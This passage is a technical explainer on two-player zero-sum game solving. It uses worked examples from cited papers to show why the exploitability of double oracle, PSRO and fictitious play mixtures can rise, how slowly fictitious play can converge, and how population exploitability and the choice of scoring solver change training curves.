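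The ratio of a strategy pair's distance from equilibrium to its exploitability can be very large, even in small games. Anagnostides and Sandholm (2024), in *Convergence of log(1/ε) for Gradient-Based Algorithms in Zero-Sum Games*, use a game with three actions per player. The row player pays the column player a small amount γ if both choose their first action, 2γ if both choose their second, 1 if both choose their third, and nothing otherwise. With γ = 0.001, the only equilibrium has both players choosing the three actions with probabilities of about 66.6%, 33.3% and 0.07%. If the row player always chooses the first action and the column player always chooses the third, exploitability is only 0.001. But to reach the equilibrium, the row player would have to move a third of their probability to other actions, and the column player almost all of theirs. Shrinking γ makes the ratio as large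 as one likes.

Anagnostides and Sandholm also identify what determines the size of K in games with a single, well-behaved equilibrium. Their upper bound on K grows in three situations:

- the equilibrium uses some action with very small probability, like the third action in their example;
- an action outside the equilibrium is almost as good as the ones in it, like A in the two-action game;
- the payoffs of some equilibrium action are nearly a combination of the payoffs of the others.

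Anagnostides and Sandholm then show that extreme values of K are fragile. If independent random noise with standard deviation σ disturbs every payoff, then with high probability K is at most a polynomial in the numbers of actions and 1/σ. This is reassuring for a matrix of measured payoffs, but less so for poker. Two poker plans that differ only at a decision the player never reaches have identical payoffs, and independent noise would destroy that pattern. A polynomial in the number of plans is also little help when there are 10³⁰ plans. The paper leaves dependent payoffs to future work.

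Someone who only wants a safe strategy can ignore K, because the payoff guarantee does not depend on it. K matters to someone who wants to learn frequencies from the solution, such as how often to bluff, since a strategy with very low exploitability may still get them wrong.

### What the population leaves out

An equilibrium of the restricted game has zero exploitability when the players may choose only from their populations. In the full game, it may lose heavily to a strategy that neither population contains. Wang and colleagues separate the two parts. For each player, they take what the best response in the full game earns and subtract what the best response in the population earns. The discovery gap is the sum of these two differences, so

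exploitability in the full game = exploitability within the population + discovery gap

They state this for the players' average strategies at the end of a run, but the same subtraction works for any pair of mixtures. The gap is never negative, because the full game includes every strategy in the population.

Suppose both players of rock-paper-scissors have only rock and paper, and both use the same mixture:

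| Mixture used by both players | Exploitability within the population | Discovery gap | Exploitability in the full game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Half rock, half paper | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| One quarter rock, three quarters paper | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Always paper | 0 | 2 | 2 |

In the third row, paper earns 1/4 against the mixture and scissors earns 1/2, so each player could gain 1/4 by switching to paper, which is already in the population, and another 1/4 by finding scissors. In the last row, the restricted game is solved exactly and all the remaining exploitability comes from scissors. A solver that uses only the restricted game's payoff table can reduce the gain available within the population to zero without any information about the discovery gap, which is the further gain from strategies outside it. When double oracle does this, the discovery gap can grow from one iteration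 to the next.

The population is the same in all four rows, so the gap depends on the mixture as well as the population. It can be large even when the population contains an equilibrium of the full game. Suppose that in a symmetric game A ties with every action, while B ties with A but loses a point to C. If both populations consist of A and B, every payoff in the restricted game is zero, so every mixture is an equilibrium there. Always choosing A is also an equilibrium of the full game, but always choosing B has a discovery gap of 2, because each player could gain a point by switching to C. Wang and colleagues warn that a population containing the strategies of some equilibrium does not guarantee that the mixture a run reports is an equilibrium.

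Some poker programs compute a rough strategy for the whole game, then refine it during play by solving a small auxiliary game. *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) shows that the equilibria of this auxiliary game can perform very differently in the full game. In its example, player 2 secretly chooses heads or tails. Player 1 either guesses, winning 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, or forfeits and loses 1. Guessing at random guarantees an average of 1/2, the value of the game. A rough strategy that forfeits half the time and otherwise guesses heads can average as little as −1/2, which is 1 below that value.

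In the auxiliary game, player 2 chooses between playing on and accepting what a best response would have earned against the rough strategy. Any strategy for player 1 that gives player 2 no reason to play on is an equilibrium of this game, including both random guessing and the rough strategy itself. Kubíček and colleagues choose among such equilibria by requiring sensible play even after choices that player 2 would not make in the auxiliary game. In standard test games, this more than halved the exploitability of the overall strategy in some cases.

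### Equal exploitability, different results against weak opponents

Exploitability cannot distinguish between two equilibrium strategies, since both score zero. Suppose the row player in rock-paper-scissors may decline to play, which always earns 0, and the column player may make an illegal move, which loses a point to rock, paper or scissors. Declining every round and playing the three moves with equal probability both guarantee the row player an average of at least 0, which is the value of the game. But if the column player makes the illegal move in a tenth of the rounds, the equal mixture wins 0.1 points per round on average, while declining wins nothing.

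*Which Nash Equilibrium?* (Leal, 2026) tested whether standard algorithms reach different equilibria when a game has several. In Kuhn poker, the first player can bluff with the lowest card at any frequency from 0 to 1/3 and still be in equilibrium, provided that the rest of the strategy matches. Regularized Nash dynamics, a method that pulls the strategy towards a reference strategy during learning, reached a frequency of 0.180, while CFR+ reached 0.068. The equilibrium that randomises most has a frequency of 0.201. It did better than the alternatives against flawed opponents, but by less than 0.02, which is also the level of exploitability at which Leal counted an algorithm as converged. In the matrix games Leal tested, neither kind of equilibrium was consistently better against weak opponents.

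Refinements are stricter definitions of equilibrium that exclude some equilibria. *Last-iterate Convergence to Trembling-hand Perfect Equilibria* (2022) focuses on a refinement Reinhard Selten introduced in 1975, which requires strategies to remain sound when players occasionally make mistakes. Such a strategy also plays well in situations that arise only after an opponent's error, where an ordinary equilibrium strategy may play badly without increasing its exploitability.

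Another approach is to adapt to the opponent during play. *Best of Both Worlds* (2025) tests a learner that uses only actions found in a minimax strategy but shifts probability among them as it observes the opponent. In poker experiments, it won considerably more from weak opponents than the fixed minimax strategy did, at almost no risk. An unrestricted learner eventually won more from a very poor opponent but lacked the same protection against strong ones.

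### When a gap justifies stopping

Double oracle stops when U − L is within a chosen tolerance. This rule gives a guarantee for any pair of mixtures, however the program found them, as long as the best responses are exact and cover the full game. *CAP-DO* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) relies on this guarantee when it starts double oracle from actions that a learned model proposes. A poor proposal may add iterations, but it cannot make the program accept a pair of strategies whose gap exceeds the tolerance. If the program reaches its iteration limit with the gap still too large, it either passes the game to another solver or labels the result uncertified.

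Exact checking is feasible in their test games. A defender inspects three of 40 targets and an attacker attacks three, so each player has 9,880 possible actions. The full payoff matrix would have almost 98 million cells, but finding a best response to a known mixture means searching only 9,880 actions. The CAP-DO program divides the gap by a payoff scale before comparing it with the tolerance, so the guarantee in the game's own units is the tolerance multiplied by that scale.

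If every payoff in the model is within δ of its true value, each best-response value is off by at most δ, and the gap by at most 2δ. A computed gap of 0.03 with payoffs accurate to 0.01 therefore guarantees a true gap of at most 0.05. Errors in the best responses can be treated similarly if they can be bounded. Wang and colleagues add the two players' error bounds to get a bound on the error in exploitability. Reinforcement learning normally provides no such bound, so its failure to find a better response does not prove that the mixture is close to an equilibrium.

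The two strategies need not come from the same iteration, because exploitability has a separate term for each player. Suppose the row player's mixture at one iteration guarantees −0.10 and the column player's mixture concedes at most 0.30, a gap of 0.40. At a later iteration, the row mixture guarantees −0.40 and the column mixture concedes at most 0.05, a gap of 0.45. Combining the earlier row mixture with the later column mixture gives a gap of 0.15. A run that keeps each player's best certified mixture can therefore end with a better pair than any single iteration produced, and later increases in exploitability do not make that pair worse.

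A pair can sometimes be certified as an approximate equilibrium without searching the whole game. Zhang and Sandholm (2020), in *Small Nash Equilibrium Certificates in Very Large Games*, explore part of the game tree and use upper and lower bounds on the payoffs in the rest. They compute each player's best response with the unknown payoffs set as favourably as possible to that player. If the resulting gap is at most ε, the pair is an ε-equilibrium of the full game, however the players act in the unexplored part.

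How much of the game tree must be explored depends on the game. In games without chance or hidden information, where players alternate moves, the explored part can be as small as roughly the square root of the number of possible endings. But Zhang and Sandholm describe a game of repeated matching pennies, in which each player chooses heads or tails and one wins if the choices match. After each round, only the second player learns what the other chose. For small ε, any certificate for this game must include almost the entire tree. In experiments, they nevertheless found exact certificates that covered only a small fraction of the tree in several large games, and even in some infinite ones.

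## Why the current mixture can become more exploitable

Double oracle can double the exploitability of its current mixture in one iteration, even when it solves the restricted game exactly and finds exact best responses. McAleer and colleagues show this with a game of three strategies. Strategy 2 beats strategy 1 by one point, strategy 3 beats strategy 2 by two points, and strategies 1 and 3 draw. The row player's winnings are:

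| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| **2** | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| **3** | 0 | 2 | 0 |

### Three iterations by hand

Suppose each player's population starts with strategy 1 alone. The restricted game then has a single cell, so both players always choose strategy 1. Against strategy 1, strategy 1 earns 0, strategy 2 earns 1 and strategy 3 earns 0. Strategy 2 is the best response for both players, so exploitability is 1 + 1 = 2.

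At the second iteration, both populations contain strategies 1 and 2, and the restricted game is:

| | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0 | −1 |
| **2** | 1 | 0 |

Strategy 2 earns one point more than strategy 1 whatever the opponent does, so the only equilibrium is for both players to always choose strategy 2. But in the full game, strategy 3 earns 2 against it, so exploitability is 4. No pair of strategies in this game can have higher exploitability, since the payoffs run from −2 to 2.

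At the third iteration, both players have all three strategies, so the restricted game is the full game. Always choosing strategy 3 is an equilibrium, because strategies 1 and 3 earn 0 against it and strategy 2 loses 2 points. Mixtures of strategies 1 and 3 are also equilibria if strategy 1 has a probability of at most 2/3. Exploitability is 0 whichever of these equilibria the solver returns.

| Iteration | Each player's population | Current mixture | Best response | What it earns | Exploitability |
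|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | always 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1, 2 | always 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3 | always 3 | none better | 0 | 0 |

This rise was avoidable even with the larger population. Playing strategy 1 two thirds of the time and strategy 2 one third of the time would have lowered exploitability to 4/3.

Other payoffs make the jump much larger. If strategy 2 beat strategy 1 by only 0.01 and strategy 3 beat strategy 2 by 1, exploitability would rise from 0.02 to 2. Strategy 2 would still get all the probability at the second iteration, because it would do better than strategy 1 against every opponent in the population, however small its advantage. Shrinking that advantage further makes the ratio of the new exploitability to the old one arbitrarily large.

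### The reason, premise by premise

Four facts about double oracle together allow the rise.

1. **A restricted equilibrium protects a player only against opponents in the population.** At the second iteration, always choosing strategy 2 guarantees at least a draw against strategies 1 and 2. It guarantees nothing against strategy 3.
2. **Adding policies changes the equilibrium.** Double oracle adds a policy because it gains against the current mixture. Once that policy is in the restricted game, the current mixture is no longer an equilibrium, and the solver must return a different one.
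3. **The new equilibrium may rest on a policy whose strongest opponent is still missing.** The search that produced strategy 2 was a search for a strategy that beats strategy 1. Double oracle looks for a strategy that beats strategy 2 only after it has put all the probability on strategy 2.
4. **Nothing ties the new exploitability to the old one.** The first search established that no strategy earns more than 1 against strategy 1. That says nothing about what strategies earn against strategy 2. Strategy 3 only draws with strategy 1, so the first search had no reason to select it.

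The fourth fact holds to the extent that the mixture changes. Suppose the best response to the old mixture earns U, and M is the largest payoff in the game. If the new mixture gives probability w to the new policy and divides the rest in the old proportions, an undiscovered strategy earns at most

(1 − w) U + w M

against it. When w is small, this is close to U, and exploitability can rise only slightly. In the three-strategy game, w is 1 and the limit is M = 2, which strategy 3 reaches.

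If the old restricted game had only one equilibrium, any equilibrium of the expanded game must put some weight on a new policy. An equilibrium that used no new policy would also be an equilibrium of the old game, so it would be the old mixture, but a new policy gains against that mixture. In practice, the weight on new policies is often large. *Toward Optimal Policy Population Growth in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Lanier and colleagues, 2024) examined the first six or seven iterations of PSRO in Liar's Dice, a small version of the naval game Battleship, and rock-paper-scissors repeated four times. In all three, the early restricted equilibria strongly favoured the newest policies. The paper looked at only one training run per game, but this pattern is to be expected, since each new policy trains specifically to beat the previous mixture.

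### Solving the restricted game differently does not remove the problem

A solver that uses only the payoff table of the restricted game cannot determine how exploitable a mixture is in the full game. Suppose we change the original game so that strategy 2 beats strategy 3 by two points instead of losing by two. The payoff table at the second iteration stays the same, so any such solver returns the same mixture for both games. If that mixture always plays strategy 2, its exploitability is 4 in the original game and 0 in the altered one.

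Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, prove that PSRO can do badly with any solver of this kind, including those that use equilibrium, uniform weights or projected replicator dynamics. For any such solver, any starting strategy and any number N, there is a symmetric game with N strategies per player on which PSRO, even with exact best responses, either never gets a population that supports an equilibrium or gets one only after adding every strategy.

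Solving the restricted game less exactly can make the mixture less exploitable. Wang and Wellman (2023), in *Regularization for Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, stopped their solver early, and in a variety of experiments the resulting mixtures tended to be less exploitable in the full game than exact restricted equilibria. This fits the idea that an exact equilibrium overfits to the policies that happen to be in the population, much as a statistical model can overfit its training data. Stopping early does not add any information about missing strategies, though.

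Poker researchers had met a similar problem in abstraction, which shrinks a game by merging situations that a player could otherwise tell apart, such as holding two similar hands. An equilibrium strategy from a finer abstraction, which merges fewer situations, can be more exploitable in the full game than one from a coarser abstraction, even though finer abstractions should intuitively produce better strategies. Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues named the problem in *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games*.

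In double oracle, the current mixture can become more exploitable because the restricted game limits both players. *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) restates a theorem that if an abstraction merges only one player's situations, refining it never makes that player's equilibrium strategy more exploitable. This guarantee fails once the abstraction also limits the opponent.

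### A chain in which exploitability rises at every step but the last

The rise need not be a single accident early in the run. Consider a chain of strategies in which each one beats all the lower ones. It beats the strategy just below it by a margin that grows along the chain, and beats the rest by half a point. With five strategies, the row player's winnings are:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
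| **1** | 0 | −1 | −½ | −½ | −½ |
| **2** | 1 | 0 | −2 | −½ | −½ |
| **3** | ½ | 2 | 0 | −3 | −½ |
| **4** | ½ | ½ | 3 | 0 | −4 |
| **5** | ½ | ½ | ½ | 4 | 0 |

Suppose both populations consist of strategies 1 to k. The game is symmetric, so its value is 0, and an equilibrium strategy must guarantee at least 0. If a player gives any probability to a strategy below k, an opponent who always chooses k wins a positive amount on average, because k beats everything below it and draws with itself. Always choosing k is therefore the only equilibrium strategy in the restricted game.

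In the full game, strategy k + 1 earns k points against this mixture. Strategies further up the chain earn half a point, and those below k lose, so double oracle adds only strategy k + 1. With five strategies, starting from strategy 1, exploitability is 2, 4, 6, 8 and then 0. With n strategies, it rises at every iteration to 2(n − 1), the largest value possible in the game, and falls to 0 only when the last strategy is added.

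This game has no cycles like the one in rock-paper-scissors. Each new policy beats all its predecessors, so the newest policy always has the highest Elo rating in a tournament within the population. Exploitability still rises because each new policy has a worse weakness than the one before. The tournament does not reveal this weakness because the policy that exploits it is not yet included.

McAleer and colleagues tested a similar chain with nine strategies, in which non-neighbouring strategies draw. Double oracle's exploitability rose at every iteration except the last. McAleer and colleagues got the same result with ten strategies in 2024.

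Because of those draws, the restricted game can have several equilibria, so a different solver could produce a different curve. For example, suppose the winning margins are 1, 2 and 3 points and the population contains the first three strategies. Always choosing strategy 3 is an equilibrium of the restricted game, with an exploitability of 6 in the full game. Choosing strategy 1 two thirds of the time and strategy 3 one third of the time is also an equilibrium, but its exploitability is only 2. The half-point wins in the table above remove this choice between equilibria, so the rise there does not depend on the solver.

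### A rise without growing payoffs

Exploitability can also rise in a game where every round is a win, a loss or a draw. One example is rock-paper-scissors with two added moves, hammer and shield. Hammer beats rock and draws with paper and scissors. Shield beats hammer and draws with everything else.

If both players start with paper, double oracle adds scissors and then rock, as it would in the ordinary game. At the third iteration, the current mixture is one third each of rock, paper and scissors. Hammer earns 1/3 against it and shield earns 0, so exploitability is 2/3 and double oracle adds hammer.

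At the fourth iteration, hammer wins on average against any mixture that contains rock, so no equilibrium uses rock. Without rock, scissors wins on average against any mixture that contains paper, so no equilibrium uses paper. Every equilibrium therefore uses only scissors and hammer, and hammer must have a probability of at least one half, or rock would win on average against the mixture. Shield therefore earns at least 1/2 against each player, so exploitability is at least 1, whichever equilibrium the solver chooses.

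| Iteration | Newest move | Current mixture | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | paper | always paper | 2 |
| 2 | scissors | always scissors | 2 |
| 3 | rock | one third each | 2/3 |
| 4 | hammer | scissors and hammer, at least half hammer | 1 to 2 |
| 5 | shield | an equilibrium of the full game | 0 |

After three iterations, the program's mixture lost at most a third of a point per round to any opponent. One iteration later, the program had replaced it with one that lost at least half a point per round to shield.

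### Fictitious play moves in small steps

In fictitious play, where each new policy responds to the average of the opponent's past ones, the exploitability of that average can also rise. Suppose two players use fictitious play in rock-paper-scissors, both start with rock, and each repeats the previous move if it ties with another as a best response. They then make the same moves:

| Round | Move | Rock, paper and scissors so far | Best response earns | Exploitability of the average |
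|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | paper | 1, 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 3 | paper | 1, 2, 0 | 1/3 | 0.67 |
| 4 | paper | 1, 3, 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 5 | scissors | 1, 3, 1 | 2/5 | 0.8 |
| 6 | scissors | 1, 3, 2 | 1/3 | 0.67 |
| 7 | scissors | 1, 3, 3 | 2/7 | 0.57 |
| 8 | scissors | 1, 3, 4 | 1/4 | 0.5 |
| 9 | scissors | 1, 3, 5 | 2/9 | 0.44 |
| 10 | scissors | 1, 3, 6 | 3/10 | 0.6 |

After the third round, the average is one third rock and two thirds paper. Paper and scissors both earn 1/3 against it, and the players play paper again. The average becomes one quarter rock and three quarters paper, scissors now earns 1/2 against it, and exploitability rises from 2/3 to 1. The same thing happens at round 10, when the players repeat scissors one more time than they should, and again at round 19.

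These rises get smaller because each round changes the average less. After t rounds, the new average consists of the old one, with weight (t − 1)/t, and the latest move, with weight 1/t. Exploitability is convex, so

new exploitability ≤ ((t − 1)/t) × old exploitability + (1/t) × exploitability of the latest moves

The last term is at most D/t, where D is the payoff range, so exploitability cannot rise by more than D/t in round t. In rock-paper-scissors, D is 2:

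| Round | Exploitability before | Exploitability after | Rise | Limit on the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.2 |
| 19 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

Double oracle has no such limit because its mixture can move all its probability at once, as it did in the three-strategy game. The argument for fictitious play does not depend on the game or on how players break ties, but it does not prove convergence. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without bound, so the limits alone would allow exploitability to rise slowly for a long time. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the averages do converge to equilibrium in every finite zero-sum game.

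In McAleer's three-strategy game, fictitious play chooses strategy 1, then strategy 2, then strategy 3 in every later round. The exploitability of the average strategy is 2 after the first round and 4/t after every later round t, so it never rises. But it takes 400 rounds to fall to 0.01, while double oracle reaches 0 at its third iteration. Both methods need a new best response for each player in every round or iteration, so fictitious play's smoother curve can take much more computation.

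### How slowly fictitious play can converge

When both players of a symmetric game make the same moves, the exploitability of their average strategy after t rounds is 2S/t, where S is the highest total payoff that any single move would have earned against the moves so far. Wang (2025) points out in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* that S never falls. Each player always chooses a move whose total is S, and that move earns 0 against itself, so its total is still S after the round. Exploitability therefore falls only when S grows by a smaller proportion than t.

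In rock-paper-scissors, S grows roughly like the square root of t, so exploitability shrinks roughly like 1/√t. Wang gives exact counts for players who always break ties in favour of rock, then paper, then scissors. By these counts, exploitability is 4/(3√t) at round 9 and at certain later rounds, and it takes about 17,800 rounds to reach 0.01.

Daskalakis and Pan disproved Samuel Karlin's 1959 conjecture that 1/√t was the general rate for zero-sum games, a conjecture that simulations had long seemed to support. *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (2014) gives games with n strategies per player in which exploitability can shrink as slowly as t^(−1/n). The proof needs ties and an adversary who chooses how to break them during play, so it left open whether the conjecture held under a fixed tie-breaking rule or when no ties occur.

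Wang closed that gap with a ten-strategy game in which ties occur only in the first round and exploitability shrinks at a rate of t^(−1/3). Nine of the strategies form three copies of rock-paper-scissors. Play stays within one copy for a long stretch before moving to the next, and the payoffs between copies make each stretch undo progress made in the others.

Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, extended this to still slower rates in November 2026. For every whole number k from 2 upwards, they construct a game with (k + 1)² − 5 strategies per player in which exploitability shrinks like t^(−1/k). The players begin with a prescribed move, and every later best response is unique. The authors also checked the construction in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The rates imply very different costs:

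| Strategies per player | Rate | Extra rounds needed to cut exploitability tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | t^(−1/2) | 100 times as many |
| 11 | t^(−1/3) | 1,000 times as many |
| 20 | t^(−1/4) | 10,000 times as many |
| 76 | t^(−1/8) | 100 million times as many |

So no single power of t guarantees the speed of convergence in all games. Karlin's rate holds for some classes, including generalised versions of rock-paper-scissors in which both players start the same way and use the same tie-breaking rule. Abernethy and colleagues leave open what property of a game ensures this rate, and whether convergence in a game with n strategies can be as slow as roughly t^(−1/n) without an adversary breaking the ties.

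The slow convergence comes from the discrete steps. In continuous-time fictitious play, exploitability shrinks like 1/T after time T, according to *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026). Small steps limit how much exploitability can rise in every game, including those that converge slowly, but they don't similarly limit how long convergence takes.

### Why eventual convergence does not make the rises harmless

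Temporary rises in exploitability matter when training stops before double oracle reaches an equilibrium. Double oracle always reaches one eventually, so the rises matter little in a small game that someone intends to solve completely. In a large game, training usually stops when the computing budget runs out, and the mixture that matters is the one the program has at that point. McAleer and colleagues give StarCraft and dark chess, a form of chess in which players see only part of the board, as examples of games where PSRO may never converge.

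A longer chain makes the cost concrete. Take 100 strategies, with margins of 1 to 99 points between neighbours, and divide all the payoffs by 99 so that none exceeds 1. Exploitability starts at 0.02 and rises by 0.02 at every iteration:

| Training stops at iteration | Exploitability of the current mixture |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 |
| 25 | 0.51 |
| 50 | 1.01 |
| 99 | 2 |
| 100 | 0 |

After 50 iterations, the strategy is twice as exploitable as it was after 25, and about 50 times as exploitable as the initial strategy. The algorithm is still guaranteed to converge eventually, but this doesn't help someone who has to stop at either point.

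The payoff table also doesn't show the rise in exploitability, because the value of the restricted game is 0 at every iteration, as in rock-paper-scissors. The rise appears in the payoffs of the best responses, which increase each time. A user with exact best responses could see this and go back to an earlier mixture. In a large game, a learned response may miss the weakness, and imperfect learning can also make exploitability rise.

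A chain like this is an extreme case, built to make double oracle fail, so it does not show how often exploitability rises in ordinary games. Exploitability does rise in poker and other benchmarks, though it usually falls at other points in the same run. The rise can be reversed because double oracle never discards a policy. At iteration 50 of the chain, strategy 1 is still in the population, and a player who went back to it would again have an exploitability of 0.02.

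## The exploitability of a mixture and the exploitability of a population

In the 100-strategy chain, the mixture that double oracle reports becomes more exploitable, but the population does not, because it still contains strategy 1. To judge a population separately from the solver, researchers measure the exploitability of the least exploitable mixture of its strategies.

### The least-exploitable mixture

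The least-exploitable mixture is the pair of mixtures, one over each player's population, that has the lowest exploitability in the full game. Its exploitability is called the population exploitability:

population exploitability = min of exploitability(x, y) over all mixtures x and y of the players' stored policies

The players may mix only the policies they have stored, but the best responses that determine the exploitability come from the whole game.

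Jordan, Schvartzman and Wellman defined this mixture in 2010 under the name "minimum-regret constrained profile". In *Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, Wang, Ma and Wellman (2021) proposed it as the standard for judging populations built by different training methods. The name "population exploitability" comes from *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which uses half the sum of the players' gains, so its figures are doubled here.

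In the three-strategy game, where 2 beats 1 by one point, 3 beats 2 by two, and 1 and 3 draw, each player holds strategies 1 and 2 at the second iteration of double oracle. Suppose a player chooses strategy 1 with probability a and strategy 2 with probability 1 − a. Against this mixture:

- strategy 1 earns −(1 − a);
- strategy 2 earns a;
- strategy 3 earns 2(1 − a).

Raising a increases strategy 2's payoff and reduces strategy 3's. The best response therefore earns least when these payoffs are equal, at a = 2/3, where both are 2/3. If both players use this mixture, exploitability is 4/3.

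| Iteration | Each player's population | Exploitability of the restricted equilibrium | Population exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1, 2 | 4 | 4/3 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 0 |

At the second iteration, the population improved while the reported mixture got worse. The mixture's exploitability was 4. A better mixture of the same policies could reduce it by 8/3, to 4/3, but reducing it further would require new policies.

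The least-exploitable mixture is not an equilibrium of the restricted game. A player who uses it accepts a loss of 2/3 of a point to strategy 2, which is already in the opponent's population, to keep the loss to strategy 3 from being any larger.

### Why adding policies cannot raise population exploitability

Adding a policy to a population cannot raise the lowest exploitability that a mixture over the population can achieve. The old least-exploitable mixture is still available, since a player can give the new policy zero probability. Its exploitability is unchanged because exploitability depends on the full game, not on which policies are in the population.

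This proof holds even if the new policy is poor, so the guarantee also covers PSRO runs in which reinforcement learning finds only approximate best responses.

Population exploitability is zero exactly when some mixture of the stored policies is an equilibrium of the full game. Such a mixture has zero exploitability, which is the lowest possible value. Conversely, if the minimum over mixtures is zero, the mixture that attains it has zero exploitability and is therefore an equilibrium.

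Yao and colleagues add that once population exploitability reaches zero, an equilibrium of the restricted game is also an equilibrium of the full game. This is true of at least one restricted equilibrium, but not necessarily all. In the earlier game where A ties with everything and B loses to C, a population of A and B has a population exploitability of zero, but a solver could still return the strategy of always choosing B, which is an equilibrium of the restricted game but loses to C in the full game.

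The five-strategy chain shows how far apart the two measures can be. Solving for the least-exploitable mixture at each iteration gives:

| Iteration | Exploitability of the restricted equilibrium | Population exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 6 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 8 | 1.23 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

At the fourth iteration, the least-exploitable mixture plays strategy 1 about 74% of the time, strategy 2 about 17%, and strategies 3 and 4 the rest of the time. Double oracle instead puts all the probability on strategy 4, the most exploitable strategy in the population.

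### Why researchers rarely compute it

In a two-player zero-sum game, population exploitability is the solution of a linear program, which splits into a separate problem for each player. The row player weights its stored policies to maximize L, the payoff it can guarantee against every column strategy in the full game. The column player weights its stored policies to minimize U, the highest payoff the row player can get with any strategy in the full game. Population exploitability is U − L. In the three-strategy game with strategies 1 and 2 in each population, U is 2/3 and L is −2/3, so population exploitability is again 4/3.

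A player with k stored policies has only k weights to choose, but the linear program needs one constraint for each of the opponent's strategies in the full game. Kuhn poker has 64 of these constraints, but a large game has too many to list. An algorithm can avoid listing them by repeatedly finding best responses and adjusting the weights, as McAleer and colleagues do during training. Scoring a single population this way may take many best responses, whereas scoring a restricted equilibrium takes one for each player.

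In games with more than two players, or with payoffs that do not sum to zero, exploitability is not always convex, so a search can get stuck at a mixture that is only locally best. Wang and colleagues use the amoeba method, which moves a cluster of trial points towards lower values without using gradients. They tested it on restricted games sampled from Kuhn poker. In the five smallest, the mixtures it found had an average exploitability of 0.32, compared with 0.58 for the restricted equilibria.

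An older version of the search failed in one larger restricted game, where it returned a mixture with an exploitability of 0.83. The restricted equilibrium is also a mixture of the population, and its exploitability was 0.71, so the true minimum could not be higher than 0.71.

Estimates can also be checked against the proof that population exploitability cannot rise. Zhang and colleagues estimated it for 13-card Goofspiel, which is too large for exact calculation, and averaged the results over four runs. For Anytime PSRO, the method of McAleer and colleagues, the estimate rose from 0.37 to 0.41 between two checkpoints. For Global PSRO, Zhang and colleagues' own method, it rose from 0.11 to 0.17. Both methods only add policies, so these rises must be estimation errors. A weak exploiter makes such an estimate too low, and a poorly chosen mixture makes it too high.

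### Separating the training solver from the scoring solver

In PSRO, a meta-strategy solver can determine both the opponents that each new policy learns to beat and the mixture whose exploitability researchers report in a training curve. Wang and colleagues found that much earlier work, including the published OpenSpiel code and a paper from their own group, used one solver for both purposes. They argue that researchers who compare training methods should score every population with the same solver, because otherwise a difference between two curves may come from the scoring rather than the policies.

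Their first example is a symmetric game with three strategies:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0 | −0.1 | −3 |
| **2** | 0.1 | 0 | 2 |
| **3** | 3 | −2 | 0 |

Strategy 2 beats both of the others, so always choosing it is the only equilibrium. Double oracle and fictitious play both start with strategy 1 and then add strategy 3, which earns 3 against strategy 1, so their populations are identical at the second iteration. Double oracle reports always choosing strategy 3, with an exploitability of 4. Fictitious play reports an even mixture of strategies 1 and 3, with an exploitability of 3, so it appears closer to equilibrium.

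Double oracle then finds strategy 2 and reaches the equilibrium. Fictitious play trains against the even mixture, and the best response is again strategy 3. This adds no new strategy to the population, but strategy 3 now counts twice in the average, so the reported exploitability falls.

| Iteration | Double oracle, scored by restricted equilibrium | Fictitious play, scored by uniform weights | Fictitious play, scored by restricted equilibrium |
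|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 2.73 | 4 |
| 4 | 0 | 2.05 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 1.64 | 0 |

When both methods are scored by the exploitability of the restricted equilibrium, fictitious play matches double oracle at the second iteration and reaches zero one iteration after double oracle does. Population exploitability gives the same ranking, at 2.45 for both methods at the second iteration, then zero for double oracle at the third and for fictitious play at the fourth. From the fourth iteration on, uniform weights make fictitious play look worse than it is, because its population already contains the equilibrium.

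The second example is a synthetic game with 100 strategies per player, averaged over ten random starts. Fictitious play scored by uniform weights appears to beat double oracle scored by restricted equilibrium for about the first thirty iterations. This shows only that one particular mixture from the first population is less exploitable than one from the second. Double oracle's population may well contain a much better mixture than the one its solver reported. When Wang and colleagues scored both methods by the least-exploitable mixture in a synthetic matrix game, the curves were much smoother and the methods ranked in the same order as under the restricted equilibrium.

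The scoring solver also affects the shape of a curve. Wang and colleagues note that the fictitious play curve oscillates dramatically when they score it by restricted equilibrium, but looks much smoother with uniform weights, which change only slightly with each new policy. A smooth curve may therefore reflect the scoring more than the training.

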